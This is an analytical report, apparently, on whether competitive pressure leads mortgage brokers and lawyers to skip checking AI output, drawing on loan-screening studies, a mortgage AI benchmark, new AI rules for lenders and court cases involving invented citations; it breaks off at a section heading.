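Jiang and colleagues studied 721,767 loans that one large US bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. The bank lent through its own staff, independent brokers, and correspondents, who were brokers that worked with the bank long-term and almost exclusively. About 70% were low-documentation loans, for which the bank asked for less proof of the borrower's finances than usual, or none. The industry called them "liar's loans". The table gives the share of loans that were at least 60 days behind, or in worse trouble, by January 2009.

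| Who originated the loan | Full documentation | Low documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own staff | 13.2% | 18.0% |
| Correspondents | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Independent brokers | 24.6% | 33.1% |

Brokers' loans did worst in both columns, mostly because brokers brought in riskier borrowers and the bank accepted them, rather than because of poor checking. About three-quarters of the gap between brokers and bank staff comes from things the bank could see on the application, such as credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value.

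The gap between the two columns is better evidence about checking. Visible characteristics explain little or none of it, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that about half could be due to falsified income. They also estimate that, other things being equal, borrowers who reported twice the income had a delinquency rate about one percentage point lower on brokers' fully documented loans, as one would expect, but about one point higher on brokers' low-documentation loans.

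To measure exaggeration, the researchers split each low-documentation borrower's reported income into the amount a statistical model would predict and a remainder. Delinquency rose with the remainder but not with the predicted amount. In brokers' low-documentation loans, delinquency was 1.4 percentage points higher when the remainder was one standard deviation larger, or 4.0 points higher after counting the bigger loans that a higher reported income allowed. Some borrowers have a large remainder because they really do earn more than the model predicts. They should find it easier to repay, so the true effect of exaggeration is probably larger.

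*Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) similarly found that significantly more borrowers reported assets just above a round number than just below it. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, when the average rate was 20%. For borrowers with unverified assets, the difference was more than 40 points. Slightly overstating one's savings can't cause that much trouble by itself, so it is probably a sign of other problems. A check that catches a small lie may therefore prevent much more harm than the size of the lie suggests.

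The lender in *Liar's Loan?* knew that it was not getting full proof of income, whereas a lender usually can't see whether a broker checked AI output. The bank charged between 0.08 and 0.30 percentage points more interest for low-documentation loans, or about $210 to $800 a year on its average 2006 loan. It charged almost nothing extra for brokers' loans. Jiang and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that lenders sold so many of their loans and that there was little evidence of the differences in delinquency before mid-2007. A borrower choosing a broker has even less evidence than this bank, which had little for three years despite having hundreds of thousands of brokers' loans.

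The study didn't compare places with many brokers to places with few, so it can't show whether rivalry made brokers less careful. The closest it comes is comparing brokers with correspondents, who had less freedom to take their files elsewhere. Correspondents' loans did better than brokers' loans by 3.7 percentage points. Visible characteristics explain almost all of the gap between correspondents and bank staff but only about three-quarters of the gap between brokers and bank staff, so much of the difference between correspondents and brokers seems to have another cause. That cause could be rivalry, but correspondents also followed the bank's own guidelines and had a valuable relationship to lose, which would make them more careful however many competitors they had.

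### When lenders could pass the risk on

The bank sold more than 85% of its loans, and a lender who plans to sell a loan may not care much about checking it. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) tested this idea on subprime loans, those made to people with poor credit. Lenders sold these loans to be bundled into securities, and investors were wary of credit scores below 620. A loan to someone with a score of 621 was therefore easier to sell than one to someone with 619, although the borrowers were almost equally risky.

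The sample contained more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, more than twice as many were securitised just above the cutoff as just below it. Although the loans just above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, they tended to default within two years at a rate 10% to 25% higher than the 5% average, or an extra 0.5 to 1.25 defaults per 100 loans. Keys and colleagues conclude that lenders screened borrowers less carefully when the loan was easier to sell.

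Lenders might also have had their own reasons for using 620. If they examined borrowers below that score more closely because those borrowers seemed riskier, loans just above it would do worse even if nobody sold any. In the published version of the paper, Vig, Keys and colleagues (2010) report further tests that they say rule this out, though the question remained contested. They found the effect only for loans where the lender's own judgement of the borrower could matter. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) found that screening of low-documentation subprime loans also depended on how long a loan took to sell. That makes sense, because a lender who sells quickly is less likely to be holding the loan when it goes bad.

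Of the studies of this period, this one best separates the effect of competition from the effect of being able to pass on risk. Lenders had much the same competitors on both sides of the cutoff, but they could pass on losses more easily on one side. In the two-broker game, that corresponds to a lower expected penalty, to which a lender with no rivals would also respond. The effect looks modest next to the general decline in loan performance. At the bank in *Liar's Loan?*, the share of loans that fell more than 60 days behind within 18 months rose from 6.7% for loans made in early 2004 to 23.9% for those made in late 2007. But Keys and colleagues compared loans that were easy to sell with loans that were even easier to sell, so they may have measured only part of the effect.

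Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac insure the loans they buy against default, but lenders still seem to screen borrowers more than the two companies' software requires. *The Value of Intermediaries for GSE Loans* (Bosshardt, Kakhbod and Kermani, 2023), a staff working paper from the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, analysed 2.1 million loans from 2016 and 2017. It compared borrowers with a similar risk of default, judging by credit score, debts and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Those who paid one percentage point more interest, after subtracting the two companies' fees, were 0.35 percentage points more likely to default, a large difference given that only 0.57% of all the loans defaulted. The higher interest had little direct effect on defaults, so lenders had apparently found out something about these borrowers that the standard measures missed.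 In 2018 lenders also turned down some applicants whom the software had accepted, from 1.85% of the safest to 7.65% of the riskiest.

Bosshardt and colleagues attribute the extra screening to the losses that lenders still face. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac can make a lender buy back a badly underwritten loan. Lenders with less to lose seem to take more risks. About 0.75% of nonbank loans defaulted, compared with 0.44% of bank loans, partly because nonbanks lent to visibly riskier people. In the researchers' model, the rest of the difference is more consistent with nonbanks losing less from each default than with nonbanks screening worse. A nonbank that only makes mortgages can go bankrupt without endangering any other business. Banks had to buy back 1.08% of the 2007 loans they delivered to Freddie Mac, and nonbanks only 0.65%, possibly because many nonbanks had since failed or been sold. This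 is the judgment proof problem again, and a small brokerage is even less able to buy back a house loan.

The paper contains less about rivalry. Its model compares lenders who screen for themselves with lenders who approve everyone the software accepts and charge only enough to break even. A footnote adds that perfect competition would produce the same result as the second kind of lender, so in the model it would eliminate the extra screening. Most borrowers would be better off because they would no longer pay the lenders' markups, though some visibly risky borrowers would pay more. These results come from the model, and the researchers did not observe any market moving from weak competition to strong. They did find that where online lenders had a larger presence, banks lent to safer borrowers who defaulted less. The riskier customers may have gone to the online lenders, but the finding doesn't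 suggest that banks relaxed their standards in response to new rivals.

### How much brokers use AI

In April 2026 AD Mortgage, a US lender that works with brokers, surveyed more than 250 of them about technology. Its report, *Technology in the Mortgage Industry* (2026), says 35% used AI daily, another 20% used it regularly, and 13% did not use it at all. Most relied on general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and only 26% used AI tools for income or underwriting. The report gives the share using general tools as both 76.5% and 79.5%. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage brokers embrace AI but seek better tools, training* originally printed 79.5% and later corrected it to 76.5%.

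Three percentage points hardly matter in a survey of this size. A bigger problem is that AD Mortgage recruited respondents through its partner network and the wider broking community, so brokers who dislike technology may be missing. The company also promotes its own AI pricing tool in the report.

Respondents to AD Mortgage's survey rated technology's effect on the speed of applications at 7.63 out of 10. Asked where they planned to improve, 60.5% chose marketing and finding customers, and 33% chose document workflows. These answers could have come from brokers under pressure from rivals or from brokers who check every file. AD Mortgage didn't ask whether brokers checked what the AI produced, or whether they had ever lost a customer to a faster competitor. But 57% wanted more training, so if brokers are skipping checks, trusting AI too much is at least as plausible a reason as pressure from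 rivals.

Lenders have moved more slowly. *In a New Test, AI Mortgage Assistants Got Nearly 1 in 4 Answers Wrong* (Conte, 2026) cites a survey by The Mortgage Collaborative in which more than 80% of lenders were evaluating AI as of June, but only 17% had deployed it in production. Defaults take a year or more to build up, so default data can't yet show much about AI errors.

Conte also says lenders are under intense pressure to speed up an expensive process. According to Freddie Mac, making a retail mortgage cost about $11,800 in the second quarter of 2025, and lenders who adopted its basic digital underwriting tools saved an average of about $1,700 and five days per loan. A broker whose lender uses such tools can give an answer days earlier without skipping any checks. Brokers who skip checks to keep up with a faster competitor may therefore be wrong to assume that the competitor is skipping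 them too.

### The test behind "nearly one in four wrong"

The test in Conte's headline is *MortarBench*, which Toles and colleagues built from questions that loan officers had put to a working mortgage chatbot. They selected 47 questions and wrote four cases for each, making 188. The bank statements were artificial but followed patterns in 300 real ones. The strictest measure counts an answer as right only if it is complete and contains nothing extra. On that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 76.8%, so both got nearly one in four wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly better at 78.0%, and the weakest of the seven models scored 32.3%.

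The Close's *New Mortgage AI Test Finds Errors, Raising Questions for Agents and Lenders* (2026) points out that these are not error rates for mortgage decisions. Toles told Conte that the test was largely equivalent to pasting an application into ChatGPT and asking questions about it, and that major companies' own systems usually do better. Many brokers rely on general tools, so plenty may use AI this way, although some probably use them only to write emails. The cases also aren't typical of real files. For half of the cases that asked for a list of transactions or accounts, the right answer was that there were none, which puts a model that tends to find something at a disadvantage. A firm deciding whether checking is worthwhile should therefore re-check a sample of its own files to estimate its error rate, rather than use the 23% figure.

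The types of error are more useful to know than the score. In an average run, Gemini got 43 cases wrong, and in about 37 of these it listed a transaction that didn't belong, but it never left out one that did. An extra transaction is easier for a checker to spot than a missing one. Toles and colleagues then had the models rate their confidence in each transaction and kept only the most certain ones. Gemini's score rose to 80.5%, and the number of lists with extra transactions fell to about 29, but about three lists now had something missing. The improved tool makes fewer errors, but a loan officer who checks only the transactions on the list will now miss the omissions.

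Several of the paper's authors work for Tidalwave, a company that makes specialised mortgage software and benefits if general models look unreliable. Conte reports that Tidalwave scored 95% on yes-or-no questions in an earlier, separate benchmark. Gemini scored 97% on the yes-or-no questions in *MortarBench*. The two tests aren't comparable, but the 95% does little to support the case for the specialised tool.

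The researchers also tested how the models treat names by asking which deposits could be of foreign origin. The seven models picked deposits from people or companies with English names 15.7% of the time, and deposits from those with non-English names 74.0% of the time. A broker who follows up every flag will do a lot of checking, much of it pointless, and borrowers with foreign-sounding names will wait longer for their loans. A regulator who counted only the number of checks would think this broker was careful.

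### Suspected fraud in Australia

In all these cases the documents are genuine and the AI tool misreads them. Australian lenders have had to worry more about false documents. In 2026 about A$1 billion of suspected fraudulent loans came to light at Commonwealth Bank. Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, worked with banks and other agencies on Operation Claw, which analysed data from ten major banks and identified potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspected fraudulent loans, mostly for properties in Sydney. The ten-bank figure is smaller than the one for Commonwealth Bank alone, so the two evidently measure different things, and neither is a total of proven fraud.

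The warning signs included inflated incomes, misrepresented jobs and business activity that was fabricated or impossible to verify. Mortgage brokers, accountants and law firms appeared repeatedly across applications. AUSTRAC and its partners gave law enforcement and regulators the names of people and firms potentially involved, for intelligence purposes. AUSTRAC's statement does not report that anyone has been found guilty, and it does not mention AI.

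A broker whose name keeps appearing on suspect files may be forging documents, failing to check them properly, or just handling a lot of files. Brokers write about four-fifths of new home loans in Australia, so they will appear on most of the bad ones even if they are no worse than bank staff. If 1% of all files contain a false income, a broker who submits 150 files a year has a 44% chance of submitting at least two false ones without being dishonest or unusually careless. A broker's number of suspect files is therefore informative only when compared with the numbers for brokers who have a similar volume and similar customers.

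The direction of the errors also helps to distinguish carelessness from deliberate alteration. A careless broker who misreads payslips will sometimes make a borrower look poorer. If every error makes the loan easier to get, the errors are probably deliberate, although they could come from borrowers who have heard that this broker doesn't look closely. To show collusion, an investigator would need further evidence, such as messages about the documents or the same fictitious employer in the files of otherwise unconnected borrowers.

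Collusion needs a different remedy from carelessness. A broker who helped invent an income already knows it is false, so training and cheaper checks won't help, and the lender itself has to confirm the income. Competition might tempt brokers to commit fraud as well as to skip checks, but the loans in Operation Claw can't show that checking has declined until someone separates the cases of fraud from those of skipped checks.

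The advice Martin reported on altered documents, to use source verification and question the borrower, is meant for honest brokers. It is sensible, but following it takes time and may lose a broker the commission, while a competitor can ignore it. Source verification would be easier to insist on if it took seconds.

Operation Claw itself may have more effect on brokers, because the banks pooled their data. AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, said each bank "may see only one fragment" of the pattern. A broker who sends one false file a year to each of ten banks will look normal to each bank, but the ten files would stand out in the pooled data. AUSTRAC says some banking relationships have ended because of the project. If the banks keep comparing records, brokers will be more likely to face consequences for passing on false documents, whether through dishonesty or neglect.

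### What Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's AI rules require

The two big US mortgage buyers began applying rules on AI in 2026. Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced the company's rules in December 2025, and they took effect on March 3. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) followed in April and took effect in August. Fannie Mae updated it on October 21, according to its *Selling Policy Communications*.

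Fannie Mae's April text requires written policies on AI, an owner who reviews them at least once a year, and compliance with the company's information security rules. Lenders must tell Fannie Mae, if asked, what kinds of AI they use, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Freddie Mac's rules are stricter. They require internal and external audits, monitoring for bias and declining performance, separation of duties, and approval of the policies by senior management, according to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*. Lenders must also cover any losses their use of AI causes Freddie Mac.

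Most of this concerns how a company manages AI in general. Neither Fannie Mae's text nor anything in Cooley's list requires anyone to check a particular share of AI output. Freddie Mac's audits must follow NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001, which are information security standards, so a tool could pass and still count the wrong deposits as income. The requirement to monitor performance is more useful, since a lender can hardly tell whether a tool has got worse without re-checking some of its work. Making lenders pay for losses raises their liability share and may do more to encourage checking than all the policies.

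According to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*, the rules apply to companies approved to sell loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, or to service them. An ordinary broker does neither, and Fannie Mae's text doesn't mention brokers. But it requires lenders to hold their subcontractors' and vendors' use of AI to a standard at least as protective as its own. A cautious lender might apply this to brokers, though a broker the borrower chose is not obviously the lender's subcontractor.

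Freddie Mac deals with outside companies partly through separate rules on third-party risk, according to National Mortgage Professional's *AI Vendor Audits*. It also requires AI training for "personnel and partners", according to Best Law Firms. When Freddie Mac reviews a seller, it looks at compliance with the AI section and at how the seller approves and monitors third parties. National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance* interprets the new rules as leaving the lender responsible even when a technology supplier provided the tool.

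The rules therefore probably apply to a broker only if a lender writes them into its broker agreement. A lender that has to pay for bad loans has a good reason to do this, but it could lose business, because brokers can take their files to a less demanding lender. The rules cover every lender that sells to the two companies, but they do not require every lender to make the same demands of brokers.

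Anyone measuring the effect of the AI rules will also have to allow for other changes. In September 2026 Fannie Mae restructured its requirements on rental income to make them easier to apply, and in October it removed specific methods for verifying employment verbally, to give lenders more flexibility. Freddie Mac now tells lenders to use fraud trends when deciding which extra loans to sample. Clearer rules could reduce the number of miscalculated rental incomes, and better sampling could increase the number of frauds caught, without any change in how carefully brokers check.

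### Whether rivalry has reduced the checking of AI output

There is no good evidence yet that competition has made mortgage brokers check AI output less. The suspicion is reasonable, because mortgage broking has most of the features that make skipping checks profitable in the two-broker game, including hidden checks and fixed commissions. But brokers usually bear so little of the harm from a bad loan that many might skip checks even without a competitor. The studies of the housing boom also suggest this, since their clearest result is that lenders screened less when they could pass the loss on.

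A regulator who had to act now would do better to start with liability and lenders' own checks. Limiting competition between brokers would be hard to justify on this evidence. It would give borrowers less choice, and it wouldn't make brokers check files if they have little to lose from a bad one.

Lenders could find out more from records they already have. A US credit report usually shows whether other lenders have recently looked at the borrower's credit, often a sign that the borrower is shopping around. Within each broker's AI-prepared files, a lender could compare how often the broker confirmed income for borrowers who were shopping around and for those who weren't. The broker, the tool and the commission arrangement would be the same in both groups, so neither low liability nor general trust in the tool would explain a difference. Borrowers who apply in several places may also have more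 complicated finances or a tighter deadline, so the lender should compare people with similar jobs, credit scores and closing dates.

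## Court filings with invented citations: who files them and why

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited six court opinions ChatGPT had made up. When the opposing lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two lawyers tried to hide how they had found them, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis still added its full text and removed it only some days later, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

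### A count of the errors that courts noticed

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving invented citations. It held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 712 at the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

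Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. It also includes some decisions in which the AI use remained an allegation. Many entries record only a warning, and some involve no invented citation. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a total of 2,203 matters in October 2026. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

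An invented citation therefore enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, according to UNC Law Library. Nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed or how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the count.

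The quarterly number of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models. Some of it is probably due to late recording. Of the 2,203 matters Demir mentions, 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found about a quarter of those 939 after that. If a fifth of the decisions from the third quarter of 2026 are still missing, that quarter had about as many as the first.

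### Filers who have no rivals

In October 2026 the database had 1,492 US entries. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. People who represent themselves have no customers to lose, so competition can't explain why they didn't check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that courts think these people often don't know that AI invents cases or have no good way to look cases up. Anyone using the database as evidence about competition should exclude their entries, which are 59% of the US total.

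US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. The Crown Prosecution Service doesn't compete for clients, but a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a made-up case in the High Court, apparently because an internet search had returned an AI response, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). There are too few such cases to show whether government lawyers check more or less than private ones, but they show that a lawyer can skip a check without pressure from competitors.

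### Small firms and large firms

The best analysis of the lawyers in the database is Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford study of 114 US cases with court orders from June 2023 to October 2025. The cases involved 127 law firms and two government offices. Solo practices made up 50.4% of these 129, and firms with 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. Only 11 firms were larger. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, typically because the lawyer had no website.

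Most law firms are small, so these shares do not show that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices" but gives no figures. The comparison also depends on whether one counts lawyers or firms. In a town with 50 lawyers who work alone and one firm of 50, solo practices have half the lawyers but are 98% of the firms. Pfefferkorn counted firms, so even a 90% share for small ones might be no more than expected.

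It would be better to compare this figure with the share of AI-assisted briefs that small firms file. If they file 90% of those briefs, a small firm's brief is no more likely to end up in the database than a large firm's. If they file 60%, it is about six times as likely. A researcher could avoid the problem by drawing a random sample of briefs from court records, looking up every citation and comparing error rates by firm size.

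The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 64 of the 114 cases and the defendant's in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and family cases. Many plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of the winnings, so they earn nothing extra for an hour of checking, whereas a defence lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for it. That would make checking less attractive to plaintiffs' lawyers even if they had no rivals. Another possible explanation is that small firms represent more plaintiffs, but Pfefferkorn doesn't report firm size separately for each side.

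Only 34 of the cases identified the AI tool. Eighteen of these involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools. In Vaquill's larger count from October 2026, 117 entries named a tool, including roughly 30 to 40 that named a product sold to lawyers. Lawyers who pay for a specialised tool evidently still need to check its output. Demir cites an earlier test in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

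Some lawyers at large firms also skip checks, which complicates the idea that lawyers do so because they can't afford them. Pfefferkorn's sample includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions hallucinations in filings by prominent firms as recently as April 2026. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the lawyer who filed false quotations in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff.

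Large firms also compete on price, and the client demands that Haber writes about came from a big company. But a firm that wanted to save money on checking would presumably cut the most expensive checks first, and looking up whether a case exists is one of the cheapest.

### The explanations lawyers give

In the early cases, lawyers often described trusting AI too much. They said they hadn't known it could make things up, or had thought of it as a legal database like Westlaw. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* points out that this excuse has become less convincing since 2024, because the American Bar Association and several state bars have told lawyers to learn what these tools can and can't do before using them.

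Some lawyers now say they thought the AI tool checked citations. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, State Farm's outside lawyers admitted that cases cited across eight filings did not exist. The lawyer who used the AI tool believed it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. Lawyers also rely on drafts by other people. Some of the cases in Pfefferkorn's sample involved more than one firm, for example because local lawyers had filed a brief that another firm wrote.

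Other lawyers blame a lack of time, as in three cases that Liu and colleagues cite. Competition may or may not have caused this. Courts set the deadlines, and filing a brief early wins a lawyer no extra clients, so speed gives litigators little of the competitive advantage it gives brokers. Competition could still leave lawyers short of time by pushing down fees until they have to take on too many cases. But heavy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives also take up lawyers' time, as they did long before AI.

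Feldman gave cost as one explanation in the *Flycatcher* case. Legal database subscriptions are expensive, but Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that anyone can now look up a citation for free on CourtListener, a public collection of court records. CourtListener's coverage is incomplete, so a lawyer may still need another source to confirm an obscure case.

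| Explanation | Reason it fits best | What would point to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know that AI invents cases | Over-trust | Skipping checks again after finding out |
| Thought the tool checked its own citations | Over-trust | Choosing a cheaper tool to match a rival's fees |
| Relied on a colleague's draft | Over-trust, but in a person | Dropping a second review to cut fees |
| Ran out of time | Unclear | Taking on more cases because fees had fallen |
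| Could not afford a legal database | Competition, or a check that seemed not worth its cost | Losing clients to cheaper lawyers |

These explanations are weak evidence, because lawyers usually give them to a judge who is deciding whether to punish them, and ignorance sounds more forgivable than laziness. One Colorado lawyer falsely blamed an intern, according to Vaquill. Hardly anyone would tell a judge that checking the citations wasn't worth the money, so the explanations probably understate how often that was the reason.

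Lawyers' behavior after they are caught is better evidence of why they file invented citations. A lawyer who trusted the tool too much should start checking its output. According to Scientific American, an Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Ignorance can't explain the second mistake, because the lawyer already knew about the problem. In Pfefferkorn's sample, five lawyers accounted for 12 of the 114 cases, although some of them may have filed all their faulty briefs before anyone noticed the first. None of these repeat cases shows that the lawyer was under pressure from competitors, and carelessness would explain them just as well.

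### How often AI tools invent citations

A lawyer's reason to check also depends on how often the tool is wrong. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited more obscure cases, which are harder to check.

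Liu and colleagues conclude that better models won't solve the problem. But the newest of their eight models dates from late 2025, and more recent models do much better in at least one test. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested models on questions about Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Weak models did far worse. The questions called for sections of Thai statutes, which may be easier to cite correctly than US cases.

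The next table applies these rates to a brief with 20 citations. Suppose that somebody catches an invented citation 80% of the time, and that getting caught costs the lawyer $5,000 in penalties, wasted time and lost business. Looking up all 20 citations takes 40 minutes, which costs $200 at $300 an hour. (Apart from the error rates, these numbers are invented. The calculation also treats errors as independent, although in practice they probably cluster in briefs on points that no real case supports.)

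| AI model | Share of citations invented | Chance of at least one in the brief | Expected penalty for not looking them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 99.7% | $3,990 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1.23% | 22% | $880 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 74% | $2,970 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Thai law) | 0.02% | 0.4% | $16 |

A lawyer who knew these numbers would look up every citation from any of the three ChatGPT models out of self-interest, even if only 30% of invented citations were caught, as in the broker example. Price competition wouldn't change this, because skipping the lookup costs more than it saves. Most of the lawyers who filed invented citations from these models therefore probably misjudged the risk. But some may have been short of time, since a lawyer with a brief due at midnight may value 40 minutes at far more than $200.

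At the error rate of Claude Fable 5.2, looking up a citation no longer saves the lawyer more than it costs. It may not be worthwhile for society either, unless an invented citation does more than about $50,000 of harm. If lawyers switch to models this accurate, the number of invented citations could keep falling while fewer lawyers check for them.

Real citations that don't support the argument are a bigger problem than invented ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 models. Only 1.6% referred to a law that did not exist, but 45.2% referred to a real one that didn't support the claim. The models differed widely, and GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right. Demir gave models a cited US case and asked them to choose its holding from a list that sometimes left out the right answer. The models could answer "none", but when the right answer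 was missing, six generative models chose a wrong one between 38% and 86% of the time. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

Somebody has to read the case to catch such an error. At 15 minutes each, reading 20 cases would take five hours and cost $1,500. If competition makes lawyers check less, they are more likely to skip this reading than a two-minute lookup. Cases like *Mata* are therefore a poor place to look for the effect of competition, even though they get most of the attention.

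### The opposing lawyer as a checker

Litigation is unusual because somebody on the other side is paid to find errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 study in which service workers failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. In court, by contrast, the opposing lawyer has to read the brief to answer it, can look up a citation in minutes, and gains if the case doesn't exist. Bloomberg Government notes that opponents have also learned to seek payment for time spent on invented citations.

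In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske* told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained false quotations. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. The defendants caught those too, according to Brinsa. A borrower's file gets far less scrutiny, because no one who reads it is trying to prove the broker wrong.

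But an opponent will probably keep quiet about mistakes that help their side. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. As Hicks says, catching such mistakes takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. The client will rarely know enough law to notice them, so this part of a lawyer's work remains a credence good even when an opponent checks every citation.

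Opponents also miss errors that they would have benefited from finding. In one case listed in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), the court punished a lawyer for fabricated citations but refused to award money to the other side, which had failed to alert the court to them. In *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (June 2026), Amir reported that lawyers on both sides of a case had relied on AI. A lawyer who relies on an AI tool to read the other side's brief may miss errors that the other side's tool made.

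Opponents without a lawyer are even less likely to catch invented citations than those with one. To test whether lawyers check citations because they fear getting caught, a researcher could compare briefs that the same lawyers filed against opponents with and without a lawyer. If invented citations are more common in briefs against opponents without one, the lawyers probably adjust their checking to the risk of getting caught. If they are equally common, too much trust in AI or general carelessness is a more likely explanation.

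When the opponent misses an invented citation, the judge has to find it. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, found that five cases cited in a motion didn't exist, and had to research lawyers' misuse of AI instead of settling a routine procedural question. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas whose docket is one of the busiest in the country, wrote that there were "scant resources to spare" for finding such citations.

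## Whether sanctions and filing rules make lawyers check

A judge who finds an invented citation can already punish whoever signed the filing, without a special law on AI. Several US states still adopted or proposed new rules in 2026. The penalties and rules will do little unless they lead lawyers to check citations they would otherwise have left unchecked.

### Duties older than the new rules

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a civil filing in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. A judge can penalise a breach, but only enough to deter that lawyer and others in a similar position. The lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility. Lawyers can't excuse a mistake by pointing to its source. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*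 (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held a former Assistant US Attorney accountable for fabricated authorities "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief".

Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants a lawyer penalized must first send the lawyer the motion and wait 21 days, and can't file it if the lawyer withdraws or corrects the brief in that time. If judges never acted on their own, lawyers could file unchecked briefs and correct any errors the other side found, without any Rule 11 penalty. The rule therefore deters unchecked filing mainly because judges can start proceedings themselves.

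The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the association's model conduct rules to AI. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on those model rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent checking an AI draft, but not for hours they didn't work. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also cover verification and fees, and Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports the same ban on billing for saved time. If competition pushes more firms from hourly billing to fixed fees, they could no longer charge extra for checking, which would weaken their incentive to check even though their duties would stay the same.

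In England, the High Court set out a similar duty in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or are relying on someone else's. In a case heard alongside *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on the client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. Lawyers who fail to check risk public criticism, costs orders, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The judges found guidance alone had not been enough, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps.

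### From a $250 payment to a lost case

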